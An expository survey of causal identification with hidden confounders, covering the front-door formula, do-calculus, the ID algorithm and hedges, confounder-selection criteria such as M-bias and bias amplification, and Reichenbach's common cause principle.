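Critics often object that mediators rarely meet the front-door conditions. Guo, Wen and Shpitser (2026), in *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding*, agree that hidden causes of a treatment and an outcome often also affect the mediator. If researchers can measure the causes that affect the mediator, they can find the treatment's effect on the outcome with a modified front-door formula that averages over the levels of those causes, even if other confounders of the two stay hidden.

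### Confounded components

The front-door graph and its two broken versions all contain the edge X ↔ Y, so a hidden confounder of treatment and outcome does not by itself determine whether the effect is identified. *A General Identification Condition for Causal Effects* (Tian and Pearl, 2002) gives a better test, which sorts the observed variables into confounded components. Two variables belong to the same component if a chain of bidirected edges connects them, and a variable with no bidirected edges is a component by itself. The front-door graph has the components {X, Y} and {Z}.

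The distribution of the observed variables always splits into one factor per component. In the front-door graph,

P(x, z, y) = P(z | x) × Σ P(u) × P(x | u) × P(y | z, u)

where P(z | x) is the factor of {Z} and the sum over u is the factor of {X, Y}. Each factor is the distribution its component would have if an experimenter set all the other variables. Tian and Pearl prove that an analyst can calculate every factor from the records, even though the formulas contain hidden variables. One lists the observed variables with causes before effects and multiplies together, for each variable in the component, its probability given everything earlier in the list. For {X, Y}, this gives P(x) × P(y | x, z).

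Intervening on X deletes the term P(x | u) from the factor of {X, Y}. The value x appears nowhere else in that factor, and the probabilities P(x | u) add up to one over the values of X. Deleting the term therefore has the same result as summing the whole factor over X, and the analyst can do that with the records:

Σ P(x′) × P(y | x′, z)

Multiplying by P(z | x) and summing over Z gives the front-door formula.

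In the bow graph, X is a direct cause of Y, and a hidden variable U causes both. The factor of {X, Y} is the sum over u of P(u) × P(x | u) × P(y | x, u). Because x also appears in the last term, summing over X would mix the outcomes of treated and untreated people, so it would not give P(y | do(x)).

Tian and Pearl's test follows from this. The effect of X on all the other variables together is identified if and only if no chain of bidirected edges connects X to one of its children, the variables it affects directly. In the front-door graph, the only child of X is Z, which has no bidirected edges, so the effect is identified. Adding Z ↔ Y makes the effect unidentifiable because the chain X ↔ Y ↔ Z connects X to its child Z. Adding X → Y instead also makes it unidentifiable, because Y becomes a child of X and X ↔ Y already connects them.

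The test also explains Pearl's claims about Cochran's eelworms. The components of that graph are {X, Z1, Z3}, {Z2} and {Y}, and the children of the fumigants X are Z2 and Y, so the effect is identified. The calculation gives the formula in Pearl's paper:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z2, z3) × P(z2 | x, z1) × Σ P(z3 | x′, z1, z2) × P(x′, z1)

where the outer sum runs over the three eelworm counts and the inner one over x′. A hidden confounder of Z2 and Y would merge their components, but neither would join the component of X. A hidden confounder of Z3 and Y would put the yield in the same component as the fumigants, and the formula would no longer hold.

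If only one outcome matters, the analyst can first delete every variable that does not influence it. For example, a hidden confounder shared by a treatment and one of its side effects does not block identification if the side effect does not influence the outcome. Passing the test in the smaller graph is enough to identify the effect on that outcome.

It isn't necessary, however. Consider a graph A → B → X → Y with the edges A ↔ X and A ↔ Y, which researchers call the napkin graph. The chain X ↔ A ↔ Y leads from X to its child, so the graph fails the test. But if an experimenter set B, the only remaining back-door path from X to Y would be X ↔ A ↔ Y, where A is a collider and blocks it. The result of setting B is available by adjusting for A, so the effect of X is

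P(y | do(x)) = [Σ P(x, y | a, b) × P(a)] / [Σ P(x | a, b) × P(a)]

with both sums over A, and with any value for b.

### The rules of do-calculus

Identifying the effect in the napkin graph involved imagining an intervention on one variable and then replacing an intervention on another with an observation. Pearl's 1995 paper gives three rules for such steps, together called do-calculus. In each rule, X is a set of variables already set by intervention, so the graph has no arrows into X, and W is a set of observed variables.

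- **Ignoring an observation:** P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W block every path between Z and Y.
- **Exchanging an action for an observation:** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if X and W block every back-door path from Z to Y.
- **Ignoring an action:** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W block every path between Z and Y after one deletes the arrows into Z. Arrows into those members of Z that influence W must stay.

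The analyst tries to turn an expression that contains "do" into one that does not. For the front-door graph, Pearl starts with the identity

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(z | do(x)) × P(y | do(x), z)

The exchange rule turns P(z | do(x)) into P(z | x), since no back-door path from smoking to tar is open. It also turns P(y | do(x), z) into P(y | do(x), do(z)). Once tar is set, setting smoking has no effect on cancer, so do(x) drops out. This leaves P(y | do(z)), which is the sum over x′ of P(y | do(z), x′) × P(x′ | do(z)). In the first term, the exchange rule replaces do(z) with z, because smoking blocks the back-door path. In the second term, do(z) drops out because tar has no effect on smoking, which leaves P(x′). The result is the front-door formula.

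In 1995 Pearl did not know whether the three rules of do-calculus were enough to derive every identified effect. Shpitser and Pearl later proved that they are. If an effect can't be derived from these rules and ordinary probability calculations, then there are two models with the same graph and the same distribution of observed data in which the effect differs.

### The identification algorithm

The rules do not tell an analyst which one to apply next. Shpitser and Pearl supply an algorithm, known as ID, that simplifies one by Tian. It takes a graph, a distribution, a set of treatments and a set of outcomes, and it works as follows:

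1. If there are no treatments, sum out everything except the outcomes and return the result.
2. Delete all variables that do not influence the outcomes, including treatments.
3. If a variable would not influence the outcomes after the intervention, count it as a treatment too.
4. Take the treatments out of the graph. If the remaining variables form several confounded components, solve a separate problem for each, in which every variable outside the component counts as a treatment. Multiply the answers and sum out the variables that are neither treatments nor outcomes.
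5. If the remaining variables form one component, and the graph including the treatments is also one component, report a failure.
6. If the remaining variables form a component of the whole graph, return that component's factor, summing out any variables that are not outcomes.
7. Otherwise, they are part of a larger component that includes some treatments. Keep only that component, replace the distribution with its factor, and start again with the treatments inside it.

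Steps 2 and 3 rely on ignoring actions that make no difference, while step 6 replaces actions with observations. In the front-door graph, every variable influences cancer, so the first three steps don't apply. Removing smoking leaves tar and cancer with no bidirected edge between them, so step 4 splits the problem into two: P(z | do(x, y)) and P(y | do(x, z)).

For P(z | do(x, y)), step 2 deletes cancer because it does not influence tar. This leaves the graph X → Z, where {Z} is a component, so step 6 returns P(z | x).

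For P(y | do(x, z)), the remaining variable, cancer, lies in the larger component {X, Y}. Step 7 keeps these two variables and the factor P(x) × P(y | x, z), with z held constant. Smoking influences cancer only through tar, so the new graph has the edge X ↔ Y but no arrow from X to Y. Step 2 therefore removes X by summing over its values. No treatment is left, so step 1 returns Σ P(x′) × P(y | x′, z). Multiplying the two answers and summing over tar gives the front-door formula.

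If smoking also had a direct arrow to cancer, the algorithm would reach the same point in step 7, but the new graph would be the bow graph. The algorithm would then fail in step 5, because smoking and cancer form one component. If tar and cancer had a hidden confounder instead, the algorithm would fail on the first pass, because tar and cancer would form one component and so would all three variables.

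The algorithm is sound, meaning every formula it returns is correct, and complete, meaning it fails only when the effect is not identified. Huang and Valtorta (2006) independently proved the same of Tian and Pearl's version in *On the Completeness of an Identifiability Algorithm for Semi-Markovian Models*.

A newer formulation replaces most of these steps with a single operation, called fixing. Richardson (2022), in *The ID Algorithm Reformulated via Fixing*, calls a variable "fixable" if none of its effects belongs to its own confounded component. Fixing a variable deletes the edges that point into it and divides the distribution by the variable's probability given its direct causes, the other members of its component and their direct causes. In the front-door graph, smoking is not fixable at first because one of its effects, cancer, belongs to its component. Tar is fixable, and fixing it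 deletes the arrow from smoking to tar. Smoking then has no effects left, so it becomes fixable. Shpitser points out that fixing only removes edges, so it can never make another variable unfixable. A computer can therefore fix each variable as soon as it becomes fixable, without backtracking.

### Hedges

Whenever the algorithm fails, the graph contains a structure that Shpitser and Pearl call a hedge. A hedge for P(y | do(x)) consists of two sets of observed variables, one inside the other, and a group of variables in the smaller set called the roots. It must meet four conditions:

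- Bidirected edges connect all the variables within each set.
- From every variable in a set, a path of arrows inside that set leads to a root.
- The larger set contains a treatment, and the smaller one does not.
- Every root influences an outcome, or is one, along a path that avoids the treatments.

The three graphs that fail all contain hedges with cancer, or in general the outcome, as the root.

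| Graph | Larger set | Smaller set |
|---|---|---|
| Bow graph | X, Y | Y |
| Front-door graph with X → Y added | X, Y | Y |
| Front-door graph with Z ↔ Y added | X, Z, Y | Z, Y |

The unbroken front-door graph has no hedge. Bidirected edges connect X and Y, but the directed path from X to Y passes through Z, which is outside the set {X, Y}.

To prove that a hedge prevents identification, Shpitser and Pearl extend the parity argument for the bow graph. Every hidden variable is a fair coin that enters two equations. In one model, each observed variable is 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Every variable except the roots feeds into one other variable, so each coin counts twice in the sum of the roots, and the sum is always even. In a second model, the variables in the smaller set do not depend on anything outside it, and the sum is again always even.

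The two models produce the same records, but intervening on the treatment disconnects it from its coins. In the model where every variable passes on its inputs, these coins then count only once, so the total of the roots is odd half the time, whereas it stays even in the other model.

### The 2023 correction

Shpitser and Pearl also published a criterion for reading the answer from the graph without running the algorithm. Under this criterion, P(y | do(x)) is identified if and only if the graph has no hedge for it or for any problem that involves only some of the treatments and outcomes. The same criterion appears in their earlier paper *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2006). In 2023 Shpitser showed that the criterion is wrong as stated, and credited the statistician Ema Perković with bringing a counterexample to his attention. The algorithm is still sound and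 complete.

The counterexample has two treatments, A1 and A2, an outcome Y and one other measured variable, W. A graph that fits it has the arrows W → A1 → Y and A2 → Y and the edges W ↔ A2 and W ↔ Y. For instance, W could be a blood test, A1 a drug that doctors prescribe based on the test, A2 a food supplement that patients choose themselves, and Y their recovery. Diet affects both the test result and the choice of supplement, and the severity of the illness affects both the test result and recovery. Neither diet nor severity was recorded.

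The effect of the supplement alone, with doctors prescribing as usual, is not identified, because the sets {W, A2, Y} and {W, Y} form a hedge. The roots of the hedge are W and Y, since the test result influences recovery through the drug. By the published criterion, the joint effect of setting both the drug and the supplement would therefore not be identified either.

But setting the drug cuts the arrow from the test to the drug, so the test no longer influences recovery and cannot be a root. No other hedge exists for the joint effect. An analyst can fix A1, then W and then A2, which gives

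P(y | do(a1, a2)) = [Σ P(y, a2 | a1, w) × P(w)] / [Σ P(a2 | a1, w) × P(w)]

where both sums run over the test results. Intervening on a second variable can thus make an effect identified that was not identified before.

In the corrected version, the effect is not identified if and only if there is a hedge for exactly the treatments and outcomes in question. The two versions give the same answer when there is only one treatment, so the error matters only for joint interventions. Shpitser gives two equivalent conditions in terms of fixing. One is that, after splitting the problem into components, the algorithm gets stuck on at least one component before fixing every variable outside that component.

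### No assumptions about the equations

These results hold whatever the form of the equations, because the derivations use only the independences that the graph implies. In the smoking example, suppose that tar causes cancer only in people with the gene, so that P(Y = 1) = 0.2 + 0.4ZU + 0.4U. Tar is then associated with a probability of cancer that is 0.32 higher among smokers and 0.08 higher among non-smokers. The front-door formula averages these differences to 0.20 and multiplies by 0.8, which again gives the true effect of 0.16.

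An analyst who has the formula may still estimate it with a simpler model when the sample is small. Pearl notes that if the relationships are linear, the front-door formula reduces to the product of two regression slopes, the slope of tar on smoking and the slope of cancer on tar with smoking held constant. In the original example, the slopes are 0.8 and 0.2.

When the algorithm fails, at least two models with the same graph produce the same observed distribution but different effects. Knowing the form of the functions may rule one of them out. In Pearl's example, a bow graph with an added variable that directly influences only the treatment, the effect is not identified in general, but it is if the outcome depends linearly on the treatment. Pearl also notes that, even without linearity, some distributions determine the effect in this graph because its upper and lower limits coincide.

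In a linear model, an analyst can also calculate a total effect from the coefficients of the individual arrows. Without linearity, this may not be possible. Pearl gives a graph in which the effect of the treatment on the outcome is not identified, even though the effects of the treatment on two intermediate variables are, as are the effects of these variables on each other and on the outcome.

The theory assumes that the cases are independent and come from the same distribution. In *Symmetries and Causality*, Rabel and Runge (2026) extend the theory to data such as time series and combinations of different experiments, and find that confounded components and hedges reappear there.

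### Which variable to measure next

When the algorithm fails, the hedges show where a new measurement could help. *What Should We Measure Next?* (Väänänen, Cui and colleagues, 2026) considers measuring either the common causes behind a bidirected edge or a mediator on an arrow. Either measurement makes the effect in the bow graph identified, the first by adjustment and the second by the front-door formula. In general, measuring a variable on an edge makes an effect identified if and only if that edge belongs to every hedge for the effect.

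Väänänen and colleagues examined every graph with two to six variables in which an effect of one variable on another is not identified, more than 469 million cases. Measuring one more variable was enough to identify the effect in all cases with two variables, in 80.7 per cent of those with four, and in 55.2 per cent of those with six. With six variables, the newly measured variable had to be a mediator in 31.0 per cent of cases and a common cause in 9.1 per cent, and it could be either in 15.2 per cent. Every graph counts equally in these figures, so they do not show how often the method would succeed in real studies.

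Methods that use a new variable to get around a hidden confounder assume that the new variable has no hidden confounders of its own. For example, if a training course helps people find jobs only by giving them a certificate, a town could record who has one and apply the front-door formula. But this would fail if ambition made residents more likely both to pass the course and to find jobs, because it would then be a hidden common cause of certificates and jobs.

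If a treatment affects an outcome through two variables and shares a separate hidden confounder with each, no single measurement is enough to identify the effect, because researchers would have to account for both confounders.

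## Choosing what to adjust for when some common causes are hidden

Researchers who suspect a hidden confounder usually still adjust for the variables they have recorded, or at least for the confounders among them. According to *On the Definition of a Confounder* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013), statisticians and epidemiologists traditionally called a variable a confounder if it precedes the treatment, is associated with it, and is associated with the outcome among people who received the same treatment. But adjusting for such a variable can create bias where there was none.

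### M-bias

Suppose a recorded variable Z has two hidden causes, U1, which also affects the treatment X, and U2, which also affects the outcome Y. The graph, X ← U1 → Z ← U2 → Y, is shaped like an M when the hidden causes are drawn at the top. *Myth, Confusion, and Science in Causal Analysis* (Pearl, 2009) gives the example of a study of smoking and lung disease that records whether people wear seat belts. Seat belt use reflects people's attitudes to social norms, which may also affect whether they smoke, and their attitudes to health and safety, which may also affect their lungs. Wearing a seat belt doesn't itself affect smoking or the lungs.

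As a numerical example, suppose all variables have variance 1, each of the four arrows has a linear effect of 0.6, and X has no effect on Y. The collider Z blocks the only path between X and Y, so the unadjusted estimate is correctly 0. But Z has a correlation of 0.36 with both X and Y, so it is a confounder in the traditional sense.

Adjusting for Z opens the path, because the two attitudes are negatively associated among people who wear seat belts. In a regression of Y on X and Z, the coefficient on X is

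[cov(X, Y) − cov(X, Z) × cov(Z, Y)] / [1 − cov(X, Z)²]

which here is (0 − 0.36 × 0.36) / (1 − 0.36²), or about −0.15. This error is called M-bias. The rule against adjusting for effects of the treatment does not prevent it, because Z precedes the treatment.

### Six definitions of a confounder

VanderWeele and Shpitser compare six definitions of a confounder, based on statements by other statisticians and epidemiologists. They argue that people who use the word assume that adjusting for all confounders is enough to remove confounding, and that adjusting for any one of them helps in at least some circumstances.

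Some of the definitions refer to sufficient adjustment sets. A set of variables is sufficient if ignorability holds after adjusting for it, and minimally sufficient if no smaller subset is also sufficient.

| A confounder is a pre-treatment variable that | Is adjusting for all confounders enough? | Can each one help? |
|---|---|---|
| is associated with the treatment and, given the treatment, with the outcome, possibly after adjusting for other variables | Yes, unless influences cancel | No |
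| blocks a back-door path | Yes | No |
| belongs to every minimally sufficient set | No | Yes |
| belongs to some minimally sufficient set | Yes | Yes |
| reduces the bias when added to some set | No | Yes, but it may never eliminate the bias |
| changes the estimate when added to some set | No | No |

The first definition generalises the traditional one but fails, as the M-shaped graph shows. In that graph, adjusting for Z introduces bias unless the researcher also adjusts for U1 or U2.

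The second definition fails when a variable blocks one path from a hidden cause to the treatment but the hidden cause has another. Suppose that ambition leads people to get a driving licence, to take a training course and to find jobs, and that a licence affects only whether they take the course. Adjusting for the licence blocks the path that runs through it, but ambition also affects the course directly, so that path stays open. Adjusting for ambition blocks both paths and makes the licence unnecessary. In a numerical example with this graph, the true effect is 0.25, the unadjusted estimate is 0.267, and the estimate after adjusting only for the variable in the licence's position is 0.269.

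The third definition is too strict. In the earlier example of a drug and recovery, adjusting for either socioeconomic status or weight is enough, so neither belongs to every minimally sufficient set. Under this definition there would be no confounders, even though the unadjusted comparison is biased.

The fifth and sixth definitions fail when biases cancel. In another of the paper's examples, the outcome would occur in 30 per cent of people if everyone received the treatment and in 20 per cent if nobody did. The observed rates are 40 and 30 per cent, so both are wrong but the difference between them is right. Adjusting for the only common cause leaves this difference unchanged, so it would not be a confounder under either definition. Many applied researchers use a version of the sixth definition, the 10 per cent rule, and drop any variable that changes the estimate by less than 10 per cent.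 The M-shaped graph is also a problem for this rule, because adjusting for Z makes a correct estimate wrong.

Only the fourth definition meets both requirements. If a variable belongs to a minimally sufficient set, the rest of the set is not sufficient without it, so adjusting for it as well as the rest removes the remaining confounding. It is harder to show that adjusting for all such variables is enough, since adding a variable to a sufficient set can open a path at a collider. VanderWeele and Shpitser prove that every member of a minimally sufficient set is a cause of the treatment or the outcome. They then show that some of the treatment's direct causes form a sufficient set, and that adding other pre-treatment causes of the treatment or outcome to this set never makes it insufficient.

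This definition is broader than "common cause". In the drug example, weight is a confounder even though it has no effect on who takes the drug. The definition also covers hidden variables, because it refers to the whole causal graph, not only to the data. None of the three variables in the M-shaped graph is a confounder, but if a researcher adjusts for Z, U1 and U2 become confounders conditional on Z.

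A variable that meets the fifth definition but not the fourth is a surrogate confounder. Adjusting for it can reduce bias, because it stands in for a real confounder, but cannot eliminate it. For example, adjusting for the town's faulty record of driving licences reduced the bias from 0.24 to 0.11. The record would not be needed to remove the remaining bias, whichever other variable was also adjusted for.

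A researcher who is confident that a large set is sufficient can use data to shorten it, removing one variable at a time if it is independent of the outcome given the treatment and the remaining variables.

### Bias amplification

Adjusting for a recorded variable that directly affects only the treatment can make existing bias worse. Suppose the town sends a letter advertising its training course to randomly chosen residents. The letter (Z) affects who takes the course (X), is unrelated to the hidden confounder (U), and affects jobs (Y) only through the course. Such a variable is an instrument, which researchers can use in other ways to estimate the course's effect on jobs.

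Pearl (2012), in *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates*, derives how adjusting for a cause of X can increase the bias from a hidden common cause of X and Y in a linear model. Let U be the hidden common cause, and let Z be a variable that is independent of U and affects Y only through X. Suppose all variables have variance 1, Z affects X by 0.6, and U affects X by 0.5 and Y by 0.4. By the formula for omitted-variable bias, the bias without adjustment is the effect of U on Y times the covariance of X and U, divided by the variance of X, or 0.4 × 0.5 / 1 = 0.20. Adjusting for Z removes the variation in X that comes from Z, which reduces the variance of X from 1 to 0.64. The covariance of X and U stays at 0.5, so the bias rises to 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.64, or about 0.31.

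The letter brings people into the course at random, which makes the study more like an experiment. Ding, VanderWeele and Robins (2017) explain in *Instrumental variables as bias amplifiers with general outcome and confounding* that once researchers adjust for an instrument like this letter, the hidden confounder accounts for a larger share of the remaining differences in treatment.

The letter is also a confounder in the traditional sense. It is associated with jobs among people who made the same choice about the course, because the course is a collider on the path Z → X ← U → Y.

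Adjusting for a common cause can amplify bias if the cause affects the treatment much more strongly than the outcome. If Z also had a direct effect of 0.1 on Y, adjusting for Z would increase the bias from 0.26 to 0.31. Adjustment would reduce the bias only if this direct effect were greater than about 0.19. In a simulation in *Causal Simulation Experiments* (2020), adjusting for such a variable increased the bias by about 65 per cent, even though the variable blocked a back-door path.

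These results are evidence against including every strong predictor of the treatment, a common practice in studies that use propensity scores. Pearl recommends ranking variables by their importance for the outcome instead.

Amplification also occurs with yes-or-no variables. Suppose half the residents get the letter, and the probability of taking the course is 0.1 + 0.4C + 0.4Z, where C is an unrecorded driving licence. If the course raises the chance of a job by 0.1 and a licence raises it by 0.4, as before, the estimated effect of the course is 0.26 without adjustment and 0.29 after adjusting for the letter. Ding and colleagues prove that the same happens whenever the instrument and the confounder each make treatment more likely without interacting, and the confounder also raises the outcome. They also find exceptions. Pearl gives non-linear models in which adjusting for an instrument reduces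 the bias, and others in which it creates bias where there was none.

### The dispute between Rubin and Pearl

Donald Rubin argues in *For Objective Causal Inference, Design Trumps Analysis* (2008) that researchers should design observational studies to resemble randomised experiments. Randomisation tends to balance everything that precedes the treatment, so he recommends balancing all the pre-treatment variables in the data.

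In a 2008 letter to *Statistics in Medicine*, Ian Shrier asked whether adjusting for observed variables could leave more bias than not adjusting at all, and cited the M-shaped graph. Pearl (2008), in *Remarks on the Method of Propensity Score*, answered that it could, because a hidden imbalance that does not bias the raw comparison may bias the comparison among people with the same propensity score. Shrier and Sjölander (2009) also wrote to the journal, in *Propensity scores and M‐structures*. Rubin disagreed with all three letters and called leaving out observed variables "nonscientific ad hockery". In a passage quoted in *Confounder Selection* (Guo, Lundborg and Zhao, 2022), he wrote that he could not think of "a credible real-life situation" in which he would deliberately leave an observed variable substantially unbalanced.

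Rubin thought M-bias was rare and compared it to balancing a cone on its point. Pearl replied that the bias does not depend on finely tuned numbers. He conceded that a pure M-shaped graph may be rare, but argued that such structures are common within larger graphs because many recorded variables merely reflect several hidden factors. He took the seat-belt example from Rubin's list of variables for litigation against US tobacco companies. The list also included club membership and home ownership.

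Rubin also argued that Bayesian statistics requires conditioning on everything observed. Pearl agreed that a Bayesian should not ignore what she knows, but held that this includes knowledge of what causes what. In the M-shaped graph, the data identify the average effect of smoking in the whole population but not its effect among people who wear seat belts. Estimating the effect separately for people who do and don't wear seat belts and then averaging the results can therefore give the wrong average effect, even though the raw comparison gives the right one.

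### How large M-bias tends to be

Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, derive the size of M-bias for linear models. If a and b are the effects of U1 on X and Z, and c and d are the effects of U2 on Z and Y, then the bias is

−abcd / [1 − (ab)²]

This is roughly a product of four numbers below 1, so it shrinks quickly as they shrink. It is −0.15 when all four equal 0.6, −0.07 when they equal 0.5, −0.008 when they equal 0.3 and −0.002 when they equal 0.2. Confounding by one common cause is a product of only two such numbers.

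The comparison changes if the graph is not exactly M-shaped. If the two hidden causes have a correlation of 0.2 and all four effects are 0.2, adjusting for Z reduces the bias by about 29 per cent. If the hidden causes are independent but Z also affects both X and Y by 0.2, the bias is 0.056 without adjustment and −0.002 with it. In the seat-belt example, Ding and Miratrix think income and family background probably influence both attitudes, and attitudes to health probably also influence smoking. They conclude that, except in extreme cases, adjusting for all pre-treatment variables is a reasonable choice in linear systems.

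Pearl (2015), in *Comment on Ding and Miratrix*, accepted their analysis but not their conclusion. He compared M-bias with the bias that a correlation between the hidden causes would produce without adjustment. If that correlation and all four effects are equal, the formula above gives an M-bias of 20 to 30 per cent of the other bias for values of 0.2 to 0.3, and 69 to 92 per cent for values of 0.6 to 0.7. (Pearl's published figures are higher, up to 137 per cent, because his calculation omits a square.) He also noted that adjusting for Z always makes the bias worse if the product of b, c and the correlation is negative.

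In *Reply to Professor Pearl's Comment* (2015), Ding and Miratrix agreed that M-bias can be large when a system is nearly deterministic or this product is negative. The product is negative when, for example, two positively correlated causes push Z in opposite directions, but they found no such case among the published examples of M-bias they had reviewed.

*M-bias, Butterfly Bias, and Butterfly Bias with Correlated Causes* (Thoemmes, 2015) calculated both biases for millions of combinations of positive and negative effects. The table shows how often adjusting for Z changed the size of the bias by at least 0.05.

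| Graph | Adjusting reduced the bias | Little difference | Adjusting increased the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-shaped, with correlated hidden causes | 6% | 81% | 13% |
| M-shaped, with Z also affecting X and Y | 62.5% | 32.5% | 5% |
| Both changes together | 50% | 41% | 9% |

These are shares of the combinations he tried, so they don't show how often adjustment helps in real studies. Thoemmes concluded that adjusting for everything often reduces bias, but that researchers who do it without thinking about the graph won't know if theirs is one of the harmful cases. He added that he and colleagues once spent many hours drawing a graph for a study of chronic pain and depression, and ended up adjusting for every pre-treatment variable anyway.

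### The disjunctive cause criterion

Researchers rarely know the whole graph, but they may know whether each recorded variable causes the treatment or the outcome. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2011), in *A new criterion for confounder selection*, propose adjusting for every pre-treatment variable that causes the treatment, the outcome, or both. They call this the disjunctive cause criterion.

The disjunctive cause criterion avoids the failures of two simpler rules. Adjusting for all pre-treatment variables goes wrong in the M-shaped graph, where the criterion leaves out Z because Z causes neither X nor Y. Adjusting only for common causes goes wrong in the drug example if nobody recorded socioeconomic status, because that rule leaves out weight. The criterion includes weight because weight affects recovery.

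VanderWeele and Shpitser prove that if any set of the recorded variables is sufficient, the set chosen by this criterion is sufficient too, as long as no influences cancel exactly. Suppose that a back-door path stays open after a researcher has adjusted for every recorded cause of the treatment or outcome. Every non-collider on the path must be hidden, because otherwise it would be among those causes and adjusting for it would have blocked the path. Each collider on the path is a cause of the treatment or outcome, so leaving it out of the set would close this path but open another through the collider's effects. No choice of recorded variables could then block every back-door path.

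The guarantee doesn't hold if no set of recorded variables is sufficient. In the M-shaped graph with effects of 0.6, suppose Z also has an effect of 0.2 on Y. Without adjustment, the path X ← U1 → Z → Y is open and the bias is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.07. Adjusting for Z closes that path but opens the one through U2, which gives a bias of −0.15. Because Z is now a cause of the outcome, following the criterion means adjusting for it, which roughly doubles the size of the error. Guo and colleagues note that when no recorded set is sufficient, following the criterion can leave more bias than adjusting for every pre-treatment variable.

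An instrument causes the same problem. The letter about the training course is a cause of the treatment, so researchers who follow the criterion would adjust for it and amplify any bias from a hidden confounder. VanderWeele (2019), in *Principles of confounder selection*, therefore modifies the criterion to exclude any variable known to be an instrument and include any stand-in for an unrecorded common cause of treatment and outcome. He expects researchers to exclude instruments rarely, because they would have to know that the variable is connected with the outcome only through the treatment.

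It can also be hard to tell a cause of the treatment from an effect of it. Body mass index may influence how much people exercise, and exercise influences body mass index. If a survey records both at the same time, VanderWeele recommends adjusting for the body mass index from an earlier round, which later exercise cannot have changed.

Adjusting for a stand-in for a hidden common cause usually reduces bias, but not always. VanderWeele advises adjusting for a stand-in only when the hidden variable is known to be a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. If a variable reflects one hidden cause of the treatment and a different hidden cause of the outcome, as seat-belt use may, adjusting for it can produce M-bias.

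## Inferring a hidden common cause from data

VanderWeele's advice about stand-ins assumes that researchers already know of a hidden common cause, usually from sources outside the data. But sometimes an association is the only sign of a common cause, and researchers have to decide whether it justifies positing one.

### Reichenbach's principle

Hans Reichenbach gave the best-known answer in *The Direction of Time*, published in 1956, three years after his death. If two events A and B occur together more often than they would if they were independent, then A causes B, B causes A, or an earlier event C causes both. If C is the explanation, it must meet four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) sets out:

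- P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)
- P(A and B | not C) = P(A | not C) × P(B | not C)
- P(A | C) > P(A | not C)
- P(B | C) > P(B | not C)

The equalities mean that C screens A off from B, and the inequalities mean that C makes both more likely. If all four hold, A and B must be associated, because

P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B) = P(C) × P(not C) × [P(A | C) − P(A | not C)] × [P(B | C) − P(B | not C)]

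and every factor on the right is positive.

Reichenbach's example is a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. Suppose the food is tainted on 10 per cent of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after tainted food and 0.1 otherwise. Each actor is then ill on a given night with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill with probability 0.17² = 0.0289. Instead, the probability is 0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.073. The difference of 0.0441 equals 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7, as in the formula.

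The principle is about kinds of events and does not establish what happened on a particular night. When both actors are ill, the probability that the food was tainted is 0.064 / 0.073, or about 88 per cent. On the other 12 per cent or so of nights when both are ill, they fell ill separately.

### From correlated errors to a hidden confounder

In the linear form of the bow graph given in an earlier section, X = E and Y = aX + F, where the error terms E and F are correlated. By Reichenbach's principle, this correlation has three possible explanations. If E causes F, then E influences both X and Y. If F causes E, then F influences both. Otherwise, E and F have a common cause, which influences X and Y through them. In each case, an unrecorded variable causes both X and Y, so there is a hidden confounder.

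The data include X and Y but not E and F, and under the principle, X may cause Y or Y may cause X. A researcher has to rule out both explanations before inferring a hidden common cause from the association between X and Y.

The Markov condition, introduced earlier, is the modern successor to the principle. It implies that if X and Y are associated, a path without a collider connects them. If neither causes the other, that path must contain a common cause.

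Pearl and Verma proved in 1991 that the Markov condition holds whenever the exogenous terms are independent. According to the encyclopedia entry, the reason for treating these terms as independent when no common cause is missing from the model is much the same as Reichenbach's principle, so the proof does not establish that principle on its own.

The four conditions can't be refuted on their own either. Gábor Hofer-Szabó, Miklós Rédei and László Szabó proved that a probability model can always be enlarged to include an event C that meets the conditions for a given correlation. Such an event may be only a mathematical construction, so critics of the principle look for correlations with no plausible real common cause.

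### Counterexamples

Elliott Sober's *Venetian sea levels, British bread prices* (2001) describes two quantities that both rise over time for unrelated reasons. San Pedro, in a reassessment that is also called *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, reproduces Sober's figures:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level in Venice | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 |
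| Price of bread in Britain | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 |

The two quantities are above their averages in the same half of the years. If they were independent, both would be above average in only a quarter of the years.

The economist Kevin Hoover replied that frequencies are estimates of probabilities only if the data come from a stable distribution, which a series with a trend does not have. In his view, the sample contains an association, but there is no correlation in Reichenbach's sense. San Pedro thinks a single probability distribution could still describe the figures. Daniel Steel builds one by pooling two periods. The quantities are independent within each period, but both have higher averages in the later one, so they are associated in the pooled data.

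Hoover's reply may exclude too much. The encyclopedia entry notes that the troupe's illnesses are also a time series, since someone who is ill today is more likely to be ill tomorrow. Reiss (2007), in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, finds problems with the defences against Sober and proposes a different version of the principle.

Analysts often look at changes instead of levels. In Sober's figures, the two levels have a correlation of 0.99, while their yearly changes have a correlation of 0.47, which with only seven changes could easily be due to chance. But trends can have a hidden common source. Hoover (2020), in *The Discovery of Long-Run Causal Order*, studies systems in which variables have trends only because other trending variables, usually unmeasured, influence them.

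Nancy Cartwright's counterexample is a factory where a process produces a chemical 80 per cent of the time, purely by chance. Whenever it produces the chemical, it also releases a pollutant. Neither substance causes the other, and their common cause, the process, does not screen them off, because they appear together in 80 per cent of runs, whereas independence would require 64 per cent. Clark Glymour objected that no such factory exists. This is a good reply if the principle is a generalisation about the actual world, but not if it is meant to hold for any conceivable cause.

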